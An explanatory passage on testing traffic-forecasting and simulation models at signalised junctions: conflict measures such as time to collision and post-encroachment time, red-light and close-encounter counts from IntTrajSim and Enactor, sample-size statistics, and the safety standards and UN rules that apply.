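| Stop inside the junction | A vehicle between the crosswalks moves at 8 km/h or less for at least 2 seconds |
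| Stop before the line | On green, with nothing in its way, a vehicle covers the distance to the line at less than 0.5 m/s |
| Close encounter | The time to collision between two vehicles falls below 4 seconds |

Some of these events can be harmless. The red-light count includes right turns on red, which many American junctions allow after the driver has given way. With a threshold of 8 km/h (2.2 m/s), a driver who creeps forward to see past a van counts as stopped. A driver turning left may have to wait inside the junction for oncoming traffic.

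*Time to collision* is the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Ranjan and colleagues define it as the distance between the vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds:

$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{d}{\lvert v_1-v_2\rvert}$$

If a car at 12 m/s is 15 metres behind one at 7 m/s, the time to collision is 15/5 = 3 seconds. That counts as a close encounter if the limit is 4 seconds, but not if it is 1 second. In *IntTrajSim* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025), lowering the limit from 4 seconds to 1 reduced the number of close encounters in the same model run from 1,047 to 604.

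The formula works when one car is catching up with another, but not when their paths cross. Two cars that approach a crossroads at right angles, each at 10 m/s and 20 metres from the conflict point, will collide in 2 seconds, but the formula gives an infinite time because their speeds are equal. Ranjan and colleagues took their values from a module in SUMO, a traffic simulator with rule-based drivers, so their counts may not have this flaw.

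For crossing paths, traffic engineers often use *post-encroachment time* (PET), the time between the first vehicle leaving the shared area and the second entering it:

$$\mathrm{PET}=t_{\text{second enters}}-t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

Suppose car A is 4.5 metres long and enters a shared area 2 metres across at 8 m/s. Its rear leaves the area after (2 + 4.5)/8 = 0.8 seconds. Car B is 20 metres away when A enters, travelling at 10 m/s, so it arrives after 2.0 seconds. The PET is 1.2 seconds, below the 1.5-second limit that Bang and colleagues used to flag conflicts in Chattanooga.

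A tester can calculate PET from both the predicted and the recorded paths. Unlike displacement error, the difference between the two values shows whether a forecast makes the margin look too large or too small. PET rises from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds if the forecast has B arriving half a second late, and falls to 0.7 seconds if B is forecast half a second early.

Post-encroachment time (PET) can fail to detect a near miss that ends in hard braking. If a car stops just before the area where its path crosses another car's, it may wait several seconds before entering, and the long PET suggests a safe gap. Time to collision detects this case because it is calculated as if the car won't brake. PET also can't be calculated if one car is still waiting when the forecast ends, so a tester has to report those cases separately.

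### Small errors, many red lights

IntTrajSim and its successor, Enactor, are forecasting models that their developers turned into traffic simulators. Neither runs inside a self-driving car. SUMO controls the traffic lights and drives each new vehicle for the first couple of seconds. The model then predicts the vehicle's position a tenth of a second ahead, uses that as the vehicle's actual position to predict the next one, and repeats this until the vehicle has left the junction.

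The next table combines the displacement errors and event counts from Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues' *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026). The main test uses a digital copy of a junction in Gainesville, Florida, where 1,026 vehicles arrive in 4,000 simulated seconds. The second test uses the same junction without the middle lanes of the east–west road. A close encounter is one with a time to collision below 1 second.

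| | Average / final error at 2 s | Red-light crossings | Stops inside the junction | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First junction** | | | | |
| SUMO's own drivers | – | 0 | 44 | 32 |
| IntTrajSim | 0.18 / 0.46 m | 169 | 1 | 378 |
| Enactor | 0.14 / 0.28 m | 5 | 16 | 366 |
| **Second junction** | | | | |
| SUMO's own drivers | – | 0 | 41 | 42 |
| IntTrajSim | 0.12 / 0.31 m | 278 | 234 | 794 |
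| Enactor | 0.13 / 0.27 m | 1 | 82 | 534 |

IntTrajSim and Enactor both have errors of less than half a metre, yet IntTrajSim ran 169 red lights at the first junction. At the second, IntTrajSim's average error was slightly lower than Enactor's, but it ran 278 red lights while Enactor ran one. Both models were trained only on driving simulated in SUMO, where no driver ran a red light, so they didn't learn running red lights from bad examples.

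The 169 red-light crossings and 378 close encounters come from a version of IntTrajSim with an extra step meant to enforce the stop line. Without that step, the model had 175 crossings and 258 close encounters. The step therefore prevented only six crossings and added 120 close encounters, though Ranjan and colleagues call the difference small. They don't say which version produced the displacement errors. Both versions ran far more red lights than Enactor, so the main result holds with either version.

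In Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues' March 2026 paper, *Enactor*, the name "Enactor" refers to an earlier version of the model, whose simulated cars ran 199 red lights. The version in the table also receives the position of the rear bumper of the car ahead. Without this input, simulated cars began to brake in good time but often rolled past the stop line or the back of the car in front.

Average traffic figures didn't show the fault. The mean speed of SUMO's traffic was 2.82 m/s, and the version that ran 199 red lights came closer to it (2.87 m/s) than the version that ran five (2.68 m/s).

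These results show that a model can have a small two-second error without having learned to stop at a red light. The counts don't measure how often a forecaster in a car would predict a red-light crossing. A simulated vehicle spends about 28 seconds at the junction on average, and the model's errors build up during that time, whereas a forecaster in a car gets fresh measurements many times per second.

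SUMO's 32 close encounters don't measure real traffic either, because its drivers follow rules designed to avoid collisions. Ranjan and colleagues also tested Enactor on camera recordings of a real junction, but scored only distances there. Its final error after five seconds was 1.28 metres, compared with 2.45 metres for the best constant-velocity baseline. It remains unknown how many close encounters Enactor would produce if it had learned from real drivers.

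### Reporting by manoeuvre and risk

The total of 169 red-light crossings hides where they happened. In *IntTrajSim*, Ranjan and colleagues list the results by approach and manoeuvre:

| Vehicles | Number | Ran a red light | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, turning left | 127 | 39 | 31% |
| Westbound, straight on | 115 | 60 | 52% |
| Westbound, turning right | 106 | 69 | 65% |
| All other approaches | 678 | 1 | 0.1% |
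| All vehicles | 1,026 | 169 | 16% |

Nearly half of the westbound vehicles ran a red light and hardly any others did, a difference hidden by the overall figure of 16 per cent. With the breakdown, a developer knows to look for a fault in how the model handles the westbound approach. Ranjan and colleagues suspect the decoder, the part of the model that turns its internal representation of the scene into a path.

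The breakdown also changes how the stops inside the junction should be interpreted. All 44 in SUMO's own traffic were by westbound drivers turning left. Of the 32 close encounters, 16 involved westbound left-turners and 16 involved eastbound cars going straight on, so they are probably the same 16 encounters counted from both sides. The left-turning drivers seem to have been waiting for gaps in oncoming traffic. IntTrajSim's single stop is therefore not an improvement on SUMO's 44, because a model that never waits in an unprotected turn is missing an important driving behaviour.

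Sorting by manoeuvre still mixes empty junctions with dangerous ones. Navarro, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ScenarioCharacterization*, offer a free toolkit that also sorts by risk. It converts recordings from Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuPlan into one format. For each agent, it then works out the type of manoeuvre, the speed and acceleration, and any time spent waiting at a conflict point. For each pair of agents, it calculates several measures of conflict, including time to collision and the braking needed to avoid a crash:

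$$\mathrm{DRAC}=\frac{\Delta v^2}{2d}$$

DRAC stands for deceleration rate to avoid a crash, $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the gap closes and $d$ is the length of the gap. A car closing at 5 m/s needs to brake gently, at 0.8 m/s², if the gap is 15 metres, and at 2.5 m/s² if it is 5 metres.

The toolkit can divide each measure's values into bands at chosen percentiles. For example, cuts at the 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles give four bands, with the riskiest tenth in the top one. A developer could then report the miss rate or the share of wrong orders for left turns in the top band. Navarro and colleagues suggest this kind of use but give no results for any forecaster.

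A recording can look safe only because somebody braked in time. The toolkit therefore tests each agent in turn by replacing its recorded future with constant velocity and recalculating the risk. It keeps the change that raises the risk most, if the rise is large enough. In 5,000 scenes from each dataset, the agent whose change was kept was the ego vehicle in 34 per cent of scenes from Waymo, 28 per cent from Argoverse 2 and 20 per cent from nuPlan. At a junction, this test would pick out scenes in which one driver's yielding prevented a conflict.

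The same percentile band can represent different levels of risk in different datasets. Navarro and colleagues found that Waymo's scenes include more high-risk cases than those of the other two datasets, so the riskiest tenth of Argoverse 2 is probably less risky than Waymo's. Comparing results across datasets therefore requires fixed limits, such as a time to collision below 2 seconds.

Each split also leaves fewer cases per group. The riskiest tenth of the 3,213 turning agents in the Argoverse 2 test set would be about 320, and splitting those into left and right turns might leave 160 in each group.

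### How many cases are enough?

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0.

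| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 41 | 7% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

Even a perfect result on the 41 pairs that Hugenholtz and colleagues used for the order of passing would therefore be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 7 per cent, or one wrong order in every 14 encounters.

To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 cases if none fails, 4,700 if one fails and 6,300 if two fail. The developer has to choose the number of cases in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

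The same reasoning gives a range for the true rate of crashes like Cruise's in San Francisco, which the company called the only one in 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With an expected number of 5.57 crashes, there would still be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one or none. With an expected number of 0.025, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Dividing these numbers by the turns gives the 95 per cent confidence interval:

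$$\frac{5.57}{123{,}560}\approx\frac{1}{22{,}000},\qquad \frac{0.0253}{123{,}560}\approx\frac{1}{4.9\ \text{million}}$$

The data are compatible with any crash rate in this range, and the highest is about 220 times the lowest. To show a rate below one in a million, Cruise would have needed 3 million turns without such a crash, about 24 times as many as it had made.

Comparing two forecasters also takes more cases than most junction tests have. If AgentFormer's 74.0 per cent and the constant-velocity baseline's 80.6 per cent for the order of passing were the true rates, a test would need about 630 independent cases for each forecaster to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Running both forecasters on the same cases reduces the number needed, to about 360 if exactly one of them is right in a fifth of the cases.

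### Cases that resemble each other

These formulas assume independent cases. Enactor's test on camera recordings used 60,472 two-second forecasts from six minutes of traffic with at most 922 road users. Ranjan and colleagues warn that these overlapping forecasts are not independent.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of cases:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of cases per road user, about 66 in this test, and $\rho$ measures how alike those cases are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 60,472 forecasts would provide as much information as about 1,800 independent ones. If none of them had failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.17 per cent instead of 0.005 per cent.

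Different cars can resemble each other too, because they share the same junction, signals and weather. In IntTrajSim, a tester who had left out the westbound approach would have seen one red-light crossing in 678 vehicles and calculated an upper limit of 0.7 per cent for the crossing rate, but the rate on the westbound approach was 48 per cent. More cars from the other approaches wouldn't have exposed the fault. If faults depend on the layout, the number of different junctions matters more than the number of cars.

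Software updates cause a similar problem. Suppose a company's cars make 100,000 turns without a crash, 10,000 with each of ten software versions. All the turns together give an upper limit of one crash in 33,000 turns, but the newest version's turns alone give a limit of one in 3,300. The combined limit is valid only if none of the updates made the car worse, and the clean record can't prove that. Cruise updated its software about a month after the crash, so its 123,560 turns are weak evidence of how safely the new version would turn.

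A developer can recover some of the lost evidence by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases. This shows which failures the update fixed and which it introduced. After many updates, however, the software may be tuned to those cases, so the developer also needs cases that nobody has used before. If the stored cases run in closed loop, the result also depends on the simulated drivers.

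### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, a voluntary standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a function is inadequate for the situation. For example, a forecaster may run exactly as designed and still predict that a speeding car will turn right. Developers who follow the standard search for the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable in both known and unknown scenarios. The standard doesn't set a maximum forecast error or a minimum number of cases.

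The safety standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The safety case must cover how the system predicts other road users' behaviour. The standard also requires indicators that show when an assumption in the safety case no longer holds. For a junction, one indicator could be how often cars pass in a different order from the one predicted.

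On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted binding rules for fully automated driving, the first global rules on the subject, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate 1998 agreement.

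Regulation No. 185 is not in force yet. Under the notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the countries in the 1958 agreement have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and take effect when that period ends, in late January 2027. The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026.

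The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a March session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to a summary of the global regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This gives manufacturers considerable freedom to choose their own junction measures and numbers of cases, so the approval authority has to judge whether, for example, 300 successful left turns are enough or 30,000 are needed.

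Two proposals made while the rules were being drafted are directly relevant to junction tests. One, from 10 June and listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits. For a forecaster, this documentation should include how the simulated drivers react, since replayed and reactive traffic can give different results.

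The other proposal, which the United Kingdom submitted in April, concerns guidance on a rule against unreasonable disruption to traffic. As GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises it, waiting at an unprotected turn would count as normal interaction, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. This would allow a car to wait for a safe gap, but a forecaster that always predicts the worst case could still make it wait far too long. A junction test should therefore report waiting times and missed gaps as well as close encounters.

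More specific requirements may follow. The UN working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
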